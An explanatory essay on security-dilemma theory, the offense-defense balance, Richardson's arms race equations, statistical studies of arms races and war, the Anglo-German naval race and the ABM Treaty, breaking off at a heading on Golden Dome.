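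One useful test, drawn from Jervis's discussion of tanks, is whether a state would still need a weapon if its rival had none. France needed tanks only because Germany had them, but Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because nothing else gave it a chance of breaking through the French lines. Mobility is another clue. Russia's wide railway gauge, for example, made supply harder for any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. But these tests give no clear answer for most warships or short-range aircraft, and they can mislead. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its troops.

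### Four worlds

Combining the two variables gives four possible situations. Jervis called them worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Others cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A milder security dilemma. Example: most periods of history |
| **Others can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that the enemy can easily hunt (hypothetical) | Doubly stable. Example: Europe from 1900 to 1910, as its technology really was |

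Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's wars as short and decisive, with limited losses, and expected another like them. They secured allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets, and believed that whichever side mobilized first could disrupt the other's mobilization. A peaceful state in the doubly dangerous world has few good options, because attacking is the best way to protect what it has. Jervis therefore thought it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war to expand or to defend its position, since war seemed the best way to do both. He admitted that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

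In that situation, a peaceful state can help most by changing the conditions, for example by making its weapons harder to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they replaced vulnerable bombers and missiles. Jervis remarked that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their forces were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

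Scholars disagree about how much danger an offensive advantage creates. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. James Fearon suggested in a 1997 draft that easy conquest might instead discourage cautious leaders from going to war, because it makes war more of a gamble.

In most periods attacking has been harder than defending, but states have rarely been able to show that their forces were only for defense. Between about 1660 and 1740, for example, European fortresses regained much of the strength they had lost to artillery, but the states that owned them also had armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. Under these conditions, a peaceful state can keep fewer arms than its rival and take its time responding. It can't learn much about its rival's intentions from the types of weapons the rival buys,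 but it may learn something from the amount. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He was right to be suspicious, but a frightened state may also buy more than its rivals think it needs.

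Jervis had no historical example of a world in which offense has the advantage but states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He instead imagined two nuclear powers that relied on missile submarines when anti-submarine forces were very effective. Submarine-launched missiles are a poor weapon against other submarines, so a peaceful state could keep its missile submarines without building forces to hunt its rival's. He doubted this restraint would last, because a government that knows it would never start a war is likely to think nobody could object to its ability to sink a rival's submarines.

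The doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood machine guns and trenches. Even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure through defenses, and no state would have gained by mobilizing first in the summer of 1914. The nuclear version is two rivals whose missile submarines are safe from attack. Each could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. The engineer Eric Drexler has since drawn on this argument in proposing AI-run defenses.

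Europe before 1914 appears twice in the table because leaders act on the value of *r* they believe in, which may be wrong. After the First World War, Britain and France made the opposite mistake by expecting defense to dominate the next war as it had the last. They kept a relaxed military posture while Germany looked for a way around the stalemate.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Leaders misjudged the balance badly before both world wars, so it may not be possible to estimate it in advance. The political scientist Jack Levy went further in 1984, arguing that the concept was too vague to be useful. Writers had used it to mean the ease of taking territory, the cost of weapons and the benefit of striking first, among other things, and they disagreed about which historical periods had favored the attacker.

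Keir Lieber doubted that technology had the effects the theory required. He studied railroads, improved artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found little evidence that new technology had consistently shifted the offense-defense balance or that leaders had gone to war because they thought it had. In later work he argued that German leaders in 1914 expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. If he is right, Europe before 1914 is a much weaker example of the doubly dangerous world than Jervis supposed.

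Stephen Biddle attributed success in battle mostly to how armies use their weapons. In March 1918, after more than three years of near-stalemate on the Western Front, the Germans broke through British lines with much the same weapons as before. They had mainly changed their methods, which included short, intense bombardments and small groups of infantry moving from cover to cover. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and enormous air support, but a deep German defense stopped them. Someone judging by equipment alone would probably have predicted both outcomes incorrectly.

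Glaser and Kaufmann thought the critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Their definition leaves out first strikes and counts only costs, which deals with most of Levy's complaint. They also assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so a badly led army does not change the balance. Estimating the balance is then much like what military planners already do when they judge whether an attack would succeed.

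This only partly answers Biddle. If good methods are rare and matter as much as he thinks, a balance that assumes armies use them will be a poor guide to what real armies can do. But he proposed to rebuild the theory around how armies use their forces, not to abandon it. A better definition also doesn't affect Lieber's evidence about 1914, which concerns what leaders believed.

A rough estimate is often enough, however. If planners know only that *r* lies between 2 and 4, they still know that two equally armed states can both be safe. An estimate between 0.8 and 1.5 doesn't settle whether they can. Recent work tends to identify the conditions that favor defense or offense instead of estimating a number. For example, Cogan and Panda used four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann to assess Taiwan's use of drones in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*. They concluded that drones can strengthen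 Taiwan's defense only if it buys them cost-effectively, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine.

### How the balance changes with scale

So far *r* has stayed the same whatever the two sides spend, but it need not. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the example of a defender building a wall along its border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border gives far more than twice the protection of a wall along half of it.

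They illustrate the point with a model of an invasion. The border has ten places where an attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker can concentrate its forces, but at most one unit fits at each place, and it loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. If the defender has 2 units, it puts 0.2 at each place. An attacker who sends a full unit to one place loses 0.4 and gets 0.6 through. To get a whole unit through, it must send another 0.8 to a second place, where it also loses 0.4, for a total of 1.8 units sent.

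Repeating this calculation for larger and smaller forces shows how *r* changes, if success means getting one unit across the border:

| Defender's force | Attacker's force needed | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | No force is large enough | None |

Two states with 2 units each could invade one another, but with 4 units each, neither could. So even if the ratio between their forces stays the same, a build-up by both sides can make both safer, and an agreement to halve both forces can put both in danger. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in both sides' forces to help the attacker at first and the defender later, wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and has the advantage at any point it covers fully.

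Their historical examples are from the Second World War. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. If both sides had had twice the resources, France would plausibly have done better. In 1944, Allied deception forced the Germans to guard many possible landing places, which gave the Allies superior numbers on the beaches of Normandy. Troops on one of them, Sword Beach, were already getting in each other's way. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended all the likely beaches, while with much smaller forces the Allies might have been unable to land enough troops to achieve anything.

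Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws, which an attacker can exploit if the defender hasn't found them. Suppose a system has ten flaws and the two sides search independently. If each finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 that the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6, and if both find all ten, it is zero. AI tools that speed up the search for both sides could therefore help attackers for a while and defenders later, provided defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them.

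Missile defense probably lacks the later stage that favors the defender. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one missile, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let twenty through. The damage to a ship or a city depends on the total number of hits, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would interfere with each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure whether this is also true of drone swarms, which might be able to hover around a target and block every approach. The mass use of drones in Ukraine has since given the question practical importance.

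### Can a state show that it is peaceful?

John Mearsheimer accepts that states fear one another but denies that a defensive posture does much to reassure them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that every great power has some ability to attack, that no state can be certain what another intends, and that intentions can change quickly. He concludes that the safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. He also argues that attacking often succeeds, citing a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980.

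That count is weak evidence about the balance, because states choose which wars to start. Even with *r* = 3, an attacker with four times its victim's forces will win. When defense is strong, states can also be safe without trusting each other. With *r* = 3, A can assume the worst about B and still be safe with a third of B's forces. Mearsheimer's pessimism about intentions implies constant competition only if attack is fairly easy, or if states fear that it will become easy before they can adjust. That fear is a real concern when technology is changing fast.

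Glaser replied that competition is risky too. A state that arms for superiority may lose the race, or may frighten a peaceful rival into becoming a dangerous one. A state unsure of a rival's intentions therefore has reason to avoid needless competition as well as too much trust. Restraint may be the better choice for a state that cares only about its own safety, especially when defense is cheap or other states can recognize it as defense.

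Randall Schweller made a nearly opposite objection in 1996. He argued that if all states wanted only security, they would have nothing to fear from each other, so the trouble must come from states that want to expand, as Hitler's Germany did.

Glaser answered that peaceful states may not know that the others are peaceful. In the numerical stag hunt, two peaceful states both armed because each saw only a 60 percent chance that the other would show restraint. Schweller is right that such fears would make no sense if expansionist states never existed, but the fears can do harm even in a dispute that involves no expansionist state.

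Andrew Kydd argued that peaceful states can often recognize each other through costly signals, which are steps that a peaceful state would take but an expansionist state wouldn't. Suppose that being trusted is worth 4 to any state, and that a government is considering whether to scrap its attack forces. A peaceful state might lose 1 by doing so, because it would be less able to retake lost ground, while an expansionist state might lose 10, because it would have to give up the conquest it was planning. Only the peaceful state would scrap its forces. If the expansionist state would lose only 2, both would scrap them and observers would learn nothing. If instead the peaceful state would lose 5, neither would.

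Real signals are less clear, but they can still change a rival's decision. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is peaceful, and that a peaceful B would make a certain cut with 90 percent probability and an expansionist B with 20 percent. If B makes the cut, A's estimate that B is peaceful should rise to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87 percent. If A expects a peaceful B to hold back, that is above the two-thirds that A needed in the stag hunt before it would show restraint itself.

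Both of Jervis's variables affect how safely a peaceful state can send such a signal. If two states spend 100 each and *r* is 3, either can cut to 34 and still be safe. If *r* is 1.1, it can cut only to 91, and if *r* is below 1 it cannot safely cut at all. Reassurance is therefore hardest when *r* is low, which is also when states need it most. Recognizably defensive forces help a great deal, because a state can give up its attack forces and keep everything that protects it.

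Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. The withdrawals that Gorbachev promised in December 1988 would have made an invasion harder, so the promise was more reassuring than another speech about peace. Still, the new administration of George H. W. Bush spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy toward Moscow, and some of its officials thought the Soviet Union might only be buying time to recover. Later that year Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, which was a far bigger concession and much harder to explain as a trick.

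## Do these reactions cause arms races, and do arms races cause wars?

When attacking is cheaper than defending, two states that want only safety can push up each other's military budgets without end. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described this process in equations in 1919, three decades before Herz named the security dilemma. Whether arms races lead to war is a separate question, which political scientists have mostly tried to answer by counting how often they have.

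### Richardson's model

Richardson assumed that three things affect how fast a country arms. It arms faster the more arms its rival has, and more slowly the more its own arms already cost. It also has a fixed grievance or ambition, which would lead it to arm even against a rival with nothing. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' arms levels, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

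Here d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which the first country's arms grow, *k* is the strength of its reaction to its rival, *a* is how strongly its own costs slow that growth, and *g* is its grievance. The corresponding values for the second country are *l*, *b* and *h*. In *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, a mathematical extension of Richardson's work, *k* and *l* stand for mutual fear, and *a* and *b* for the "internal brakes" on arming.

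If both countries have some grievance, their arms settle at a fixed level when restraint outweighs fear (*ab* > *kl*) and otherwise grow without limit.

Suppose the two countries are identical, with *k* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 10. Growth stops when 0.3*x* − 0.5*x* + 10 = 0, so each ends up with 50 units. If both start from nothing and adjust once a year, each has 10 units after one year, 18 after two and about 45 after ten. If *k* is 0.6 instead, each has 10 units after one year, 21 after two, 159 after ten and 573 after twenty.

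The ratio *k*/*a* is the number of units a country eventually adds for each extra unit its rival has. It is 0.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The same rule explains why the budgets raced at an offense-defense balance of 0.8, where each state needed 1.25 units for every unit its rival had.

One nervous country isn't always enough to start an arms race. If the first country has *k* = 0.6 and the second keeps *l* = 0.3, their arms level off at about 157 and 114 units, instead of 50 each. The calm country ends up with more than twice the arms it would have had beside a calm neighbor.

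Goodwill can also make the outcome depend on how many arms the countries start with. Suppose both react strongly (0.6) but feel friendly, so that *g* is −10. If they start with 90 units each, their arms dwindle to nothing, but if they start with 110 each, they race. An agreement to make a fairly small cut could then turn the race into disarmament.

Richardson compared the model with the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined budgets rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew with the total in nearly a straight line, as the model predicts for a runaway race. But five annual totals cannot show that the two blocs were reacting to each other, and both were also reacting to crises in the Balkans.

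Governments in the model react automatically and never look ahead, bargain or attack, so even an endless race in the equations is not a prediction of war. The model also treats all arms alike, whether fortresses or bombers, and includes only two countries. *When Competition Becomes Contagious* (Seitz and Ji, 2025) describes how weapons that two rivals build against each other can threaten the nuclear forces of a third state, giving it a reason to build too.

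### Counting disputes and wars

The best-known attempt to test whether arms races lead to war is Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which examined 99 serious disputes between great powers after 1815. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates, so that the result would be high only if both had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

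Other researchers soon challenged Wallace's numbers. A product of two growth rates can be high when only one side is racing. Rates of 30 percent and 3 percent give the same product as rates of about 9.5 percent on both sides. Wallace had also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately. For example, he counted the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945 as its own case, although both countries had already been at war with other countries for years.

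In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl repeated the test with a different index and different rules for counting disputes. He found that 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 10 of the 74 others. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) then combined the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive, statistically significant link between arms races and war, and removing the disputed world war cases changed little. Sample also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. The table gives one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure.

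| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most credible of the three, and even in them, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war. They also don't show that the races caused the wars that did happen. Crescenzi and Diehl replied in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998) that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

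The link between arms races and war could be spurious, because rivals who expect to fight have good reason to arm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of countries, half have a bitter quarrel. Of these, 60 percent race and 20 percent go to war. Of the other half, 10 percent race and 2 percent go to war. In both groups, racing has no effect on the chance of war. Yet of the 350 pairs that race, 61 fight, or 17 percent, while of the 650 that don't, 49 fight, or 8 percent. Racing appears to double the risk of war even though it has no effect in this example. The assumption that pairs with a bitter quarrel race more often is realistic, since tests in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* support the idea that races are most likely where rivals compete over something important.

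A second problem is that all three studies looked only at disputes. If an arms race deters both sides from getting into a dispute, that race never enters the data. Suppose 100 pairs of countries race, 40 get into a dispute and 10 go to war. Another 100 pairs don't race, 80 get into a dispute and 10 go to war. The risk of war is the same in both groups, but a study of disputes would find that 25 percent of the racers' disputes led to war, compared with 12.5 percent for the others.

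*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this by starting from rivalries instead of disputes. It identified arms races among pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed, so that it could include races that kept the peace. Racing pairs had more disputes and more wars. The link held in a statistical model that treated getting into a dispute and going to war as separate steps, to check whether existing hostility explained both the arming and the fighting. This is the strongest evidence that races do not generally deter, although no such model can capture what leaders privately expected. Wars also often start without an arms race. By one count from the same study, only 13 of 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 came after one.

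All of these studies rely on budgets or troop numbers to identify an arms race. Nioutsikos points out that whether two simultaneous build-ups are an arms race depends on the motives behind them, which are hard to measure. Greece and Turkey have often armed at the same time, but each has also had other reasons to arm.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result about military spending in general. Using data on 161 countries over 75 years, it found no rise in conflict in the years just after a country increased its spending. A 12 percent increase was associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, or about half a percentage point, since countries in the data were in conflict 26 percent of the time. Countries that expect war tend to spend more, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so Benmelech and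 Monteiro think the true effect is at least this favorable.

However, most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars, and the decline was concentrated there. In the country data, they found no clear effect on wars between states. When they looked at pairs of countries and included indirect conflicts, such as arming the other's enemies, higher joint spending was associated with less conflict, but that test covered only 61 conflicts. The same 12 percent increase was associated with a 3.6 percent fall in long-run conflict for democracies and a 0.84 percent rise for autocracies. One country's higher budget is also not an arms race, so both findings can be true if ordinary increases are mostly harmless and rapid build-ups on both sides are not.

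### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz took over Germany's naval office and, according to Weapons and Warfare, described Britain as Germany's "most dangerous enemy". The first navy law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships, and a second, in 1900, doubled that to 38. Under Tirpitz's "risk theory", a German fleet about two-thirds as strong as the Royal Navy would be enough to deter Britain, because Britain would lose so many ships in beating it that France or Russia could then threaten its remaining ships.

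Britain was slow to react to the German naval program. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* explains that the British fleet was still directed largely against France and Russia, and that this rivalry shaped Britain's first responses. Competition intensified after 1906, when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. The government had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, and it ordered eight. Germany had not sped up construction as much as the Admiralty feared.

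In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, announced that Britain would keep at least 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. Tirpitz wanted Britain to have no more than 50 percent more. No pair of fleets could satisfy both targets, so in Richardson's terms fear slightly outweighed the restraints on arming.

But the limits on Germany's shipbuilding grew tighter. Germany was also paying for a huge army, and its parliament resisted the direct taxes that a larger fleet required, while Britain's 1909 budget taxed the wealthy to pay for both ships and pensions. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015). Bönker thinks that the outcome was settled almost as soon as the race began, and that clear-headed people in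 both countries knew it. In 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept the British-to-German ratio of 16 to 10 that Churchill had asked for.

Historians disagree about what drove the German program. Bönker attributes it to ambition, specifically *Weltpolitik*, the German policy of seeking a world role, and calls it misleading to treat the Anglo-German naval race as the prototype of all modern arms races. The timing supports him, since Germany began building against Britain while Britain was still preparing for other enemies. On this account, the program began with *g* in Richardson's equations, the term for grievances and ambitions, rather than with *k*, the reaction to a rival's arms.

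Another answer is domestic politics. Eckart Kehr argued in 1930 that the fleet was part of a bargain in which industrialists got orders for ships, landowners got tariffs on imported grain, and both got an ally against the socialists. Volker Berghahn later built on this, arguing that Tirpitz's whole plan was a way to protect the monarchy from parliament. The navy laws fixed the number of ships and the age at which each would be replaced, which made it hard for parliament to cut the program in any one year, but also hard to adjust to what Britain did. Domestic politics explains well why Germany persisted in a race it was losing, but less well why it chose to build battleships against Britain rather than take up some other popular cause.

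Fear explains Britain's side of the naval race better than Germany's. Britain imported most of its food and could not accept a hostile fleet strong enough to close the North Sea. Germans were afraid too. Tirpitz expected a "danger zone" of several years in which his fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it, and many Germans worried about a surprise attack like Britain's seizure of the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Sir John Fisher, who headed the Royal Navy, did suggest such an attack to the king. But German fear was largely a result of the naval program and cannot explain why the program started.

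The Anglo-German naval race was therefore only partly a security dilemma. If Britain had held back after 1906, Germany might well have taken the lead, because Tirpitz's building schedule was set in law and he had goals of his own. Negotiation did not help. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912, the Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. Bönker adds that Tirpitz could block any compromise the German chancellors attempted.

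The Anglo-German naval race did not lead directly to war in 1914. By then it had slowed, and Germany was putting its money back into the army. The race contributed mainly by helping to push Britain toward Germany's other rivals. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* describes Britain's 1907 settlement with Russia and the naval agreements with France that followed, though colonial disputes were also a major reason for those settlements.

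The race on land is a likelier cause. Russia was enlarging its army and its railways, and German generals expected to lose their advantage by about 1917. Many accounts hold that this fear led Germany to promise Austria-Hungary its full support in July 1914 and then to attack France. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues instead that the great powers had been intimidating each other with threats and military displays for decades, and that this drove the arming. If so, the arms race was partly a symptom, but it could still have made war more likely, because leaders who had armed for diplomatic purposes in 1912 had to make decisions in 1914 with the armies that resulted.

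### When is a race dangerous?

Scholars who applied the spiral model to arms races worried about racing too hard, while those who applied the deterrence model worried about arming too little (Maiolo 2021).

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asked instead whether arming was the state's best option in its circumstances. If so, the build-up was the right policy even if it provoked a war. Glaser considers a race dangerous only when the state had a better option, because arming then made the state less safe and war needlessly likely.

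Suppose a state that doesn't arm faces a 10 percent chance of war, which it would certainly lose, suffering damage of 100. Its expected damage is 10. If it arms, the chance of war doubles to 20 percent, but it would lose only a quarter of those wars and survive the rest with damage of 20 each. Its expected damage falls to 8, so it should arm if the weapons cost less than 2 in the same units. A statistician comparing many such states would still find that arming doubles the risk of war. If the armed state would lose half of its wars instead of a quarter, its expected damage would be 12 and arming would be a mistake.

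This test avoids much of the statistical argument, but it makes the question harder to answer because someone has to judge what would have happened without the weapons. The German fleet looks like a mistake by this test, because Germany's gravest threats were on land and the fleet added a naval power to its possible enemies without becoming strong enough to beat it. Britain's response looks sensible, since it could afford the ships and could not safely do without them.

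Whether arming is a state's best option depends partly on power, how easy the state is to defend, and whether its rival is greedy or insecure. According to GW Research (2012), a university magazine, Glaser thinks distance, water and nuclear retaliation can let a much weaker state deter a stronger one. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) applies the distinction between greedy and insecure rivals to China and Russia.

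Julian Spencer-Churchill took a more favorable view of arms races in "Embrace the Arms Race in Asia", published by War on the Rocks in 2021. He argued that a race in the region would be constructive and ward off conflict, as he recalls in *The Value of an Asian Tinder Box* (2025). There is a reasonable case for this, since China would have to cross water to take Taiwan, and if defenders can inflict heavy losses during the crossing, more arms on both sides may make an invasion less likely to succeed. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made a broadly similar argument in a 1958 essay, which the Federation of American Scientists has republished. He asked when races are "a prelude to war" and when they are a substitute for it. Huntington thought that races in the quality of weapons were less dangerous than races in quantity, and that the longer a race lasted, the less likely it was to end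 in war.

The forces now in Asia do not all fit the optimistic case, however. *Who's to Blame for Asia's Arms Race?* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, blames China's build-up and rejects the scholar Van Jackson's claim that an overly militarized American approach had raised the risk of war. It cites China's hundreds of accurate long-range missiles and its years of test launches against mock-ups of American ships and bases. Whoever is to blame, such missiles do the most damage if they arrive while ships are in port and aircraft are on the ground. An arms race that adds more of these missiles, and more weapons that could destroy them before launch, gives both sides a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

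A race is also dangerous when one side thinks it is about to fall behind. Germany in 1914 may have been an example, and Germany in 1939 is a clearer one. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that Hitler had hoped Britain and France would not strengthen their own forces while he built up enough strength for wars of conquest. They began to rearm in 1935–36, hoping to deter him and make him negotiate, but by August 1939 he was telling his commanders that Germany could hold out for only a few more years and had better fight now. Rearming slowly against an aggressor can therefore create a period when he has reason to hurry, though staying disarmed would have suited Hitler better.

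High costs can have a similar effect. Suppose a country must spend an extra 3 percent of its income a year to hold off a rival. Over thirty years that comes to 90 percent of a year's income. If its leaders believe they could remove the rival in a short war costing 40 percent of a year's income, attacking looks cheaper than deterring, and leaders often underestimate what wars cost. De Coning and Sandvik (2025), in *Preparing for the wrong war?*, a commentary on Europe's current rearmament, add that heavy military spending can cause debt and unrest at home, which may tempt a government to rally support with a foreign conflict. They say they are not arguing against defense spending itself, and that the risk depends on political conditions that governments can influence.

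It is less clear that an advantage for attackers makes wars more frequent, even if it makes arms races more likely. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon argues that defense was generally stronger in Europe between 1648 and 1789 than in the century that followed, yet wars were more common and, on average, bloodier in the earlier period. This counts against any simple rule that strong offense leads to war. It doesn't show that strong offense keeps the peace, because much else changed between those periods, including how the great powers consulted each other after 1815.

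The issue in dispute matters more consistently than military build-ups do. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) extended her work to disputes involving smaller states and found that, under almost all circumstances, territorial disputes were much more likely than others to become wars. Mutual build-ups raised the risk of war between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one.

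She also found that the link between build-ups and war disappeared among the major powers after 1945. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, because a state that can retaliate after any attack has less to fear from falling behind in other weapons. The evidence is thin, since the period contains few great-power wars and one long rivalry dominates it. The United States and the Soviet Union still came close to war over Cuba in 1962, when the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles and tried to narrow the gap by placing shorter-range ones on the island. If confidence in retaliation has kept nuclear arms races from ending in war, missile defense could make war more likely by weakening that confidence.

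## What has missile defense done to the nuclear competition?

A missile defense too weak to stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike. For sixty years the United States and Russia, joined more recently by China, have disagreed about how much this matters, and each has bought weapons based on its own view.

### Damage limitation

Strategists use the term damage limitation for any effort to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, such as the shelters, interceptors and early strikes that Kent's team compared in the 1960s. Interceptors limit damage more effectively when the side that has them strikes first, as the following example shows.

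Suppose A has 40 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying a warhead, and B has 300 warheads. If B fires them all, A stops about 20 and 280 arrive. If A strikes first and destroys 90 percent of B's warheads, B can retaliate with only 30. A can then fire one interceptor at each of 20 warheads and two at each of the other 10. It stops about 10 of the first group and 7 or 8 of the second, so 12 or 13 arrive. The interceptors stop about 7 percent of B's full attack, but nearly 60 percent of its retaliation after a first strike.

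Twelve warheads would still be the worst disaster in A's history, so the shield alone would hardly tempt A's leaders to attack. But neither side knows how well the interceptors would work in a war, and caution leads B to estimate high and A to estimate low. If B's planners assume a 90 percent success rate, they expect only two of their 30 warheads to arrive. If A's planners assume 20 percent, they expect 22. A can therefore sincerely regard its shield as too weak to rely on while B fears that it has nearly lost its deterrent.

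B can restore the old balance by building more warheads. For 30 to get through after a first strike, 50 must now survive it, and if one in ten survives, B needs an arsenal of 500. A's 40 interceptors would then have led B to add 200 warheads, and a full attack would land 480 on A, compared with 300 if A had never built the shield. B could use decoys instead, which are cheaper. If each of its 30 surviving warheads travels with two decoys that A cannot tell from warheads, A's 40 interceptors face 90 objects and stop only about 7 warheads. B could also hide or harden its missiles so that 50 of the original 300 warheads survive, which would threaten A least of the three responses.

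### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1967 Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defenses would drive both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin found it strange to object to weapons that save lives, but five years later his government accepted limits on them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 let each side defend two places, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one place. The treaty banned nationwide defenses, as well as developing, testing or deploying interceptor systems that were based at sea, in the air or in space, or that could move on land. Either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

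These terms preserved each side's ability to retaliate. A hundred interceptors around one city cannot protect the rest of a country, and interceptors around a missile field protect the weapons needed for retaliation. The ban on mobile and space-based systems made it hard for either side to expand a local defense quickly into a national one. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States built a site in North Dakota and closed it in 1976.

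The treaty limited defenses but not missiles. The United States had developed missiles with several warheads partly to overwhelm Moscow's interceptors, and it kept deploying them after the treaty ensured that Moscow would have few interceptors. The Soviet Union also deployed such missiles, and by the late 1980s it had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, several times its 1972 total. Britain, which had a much smaller arsenal, spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each of its submarine missiles with decoys and other equipment for getting past the Moscow defenses.

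In 1983 President Reagan proposed a national missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which never came close to working. He and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over the shield, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and states such as North Korea. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based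 missiles.

The United States then placed interceptors in Alaska and California. It has had 44 of them since 2017, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If the tests are a fair guide, the example above is close to the real system.

### Russia's new weapons

In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) describe this as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Most of the weapons were designed to go around interceptors. Avangard is a glider that a missile releases at very high speed. It can turn, and it flies mostly within the atmosphere, below the heights at which the interceptors in Alaska work. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly enormous distances, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Sarmat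 is a heavy missile that could approach over the South Pole, away from the American radars that face north.

Russia did not need any of these new weapons to get past 44 interceptors. Even if only a tenth of its 1,500 warheads survived a first strike, about 130 of those 150 would get through. The new weapons make more sense as insurance against defenses the United States might build later, which no treaty limited after 2002. Lamb and Grego's central argument is that rivals respond to what they think a defense may one day do, as well as to what it can do now.

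### Golden Dome

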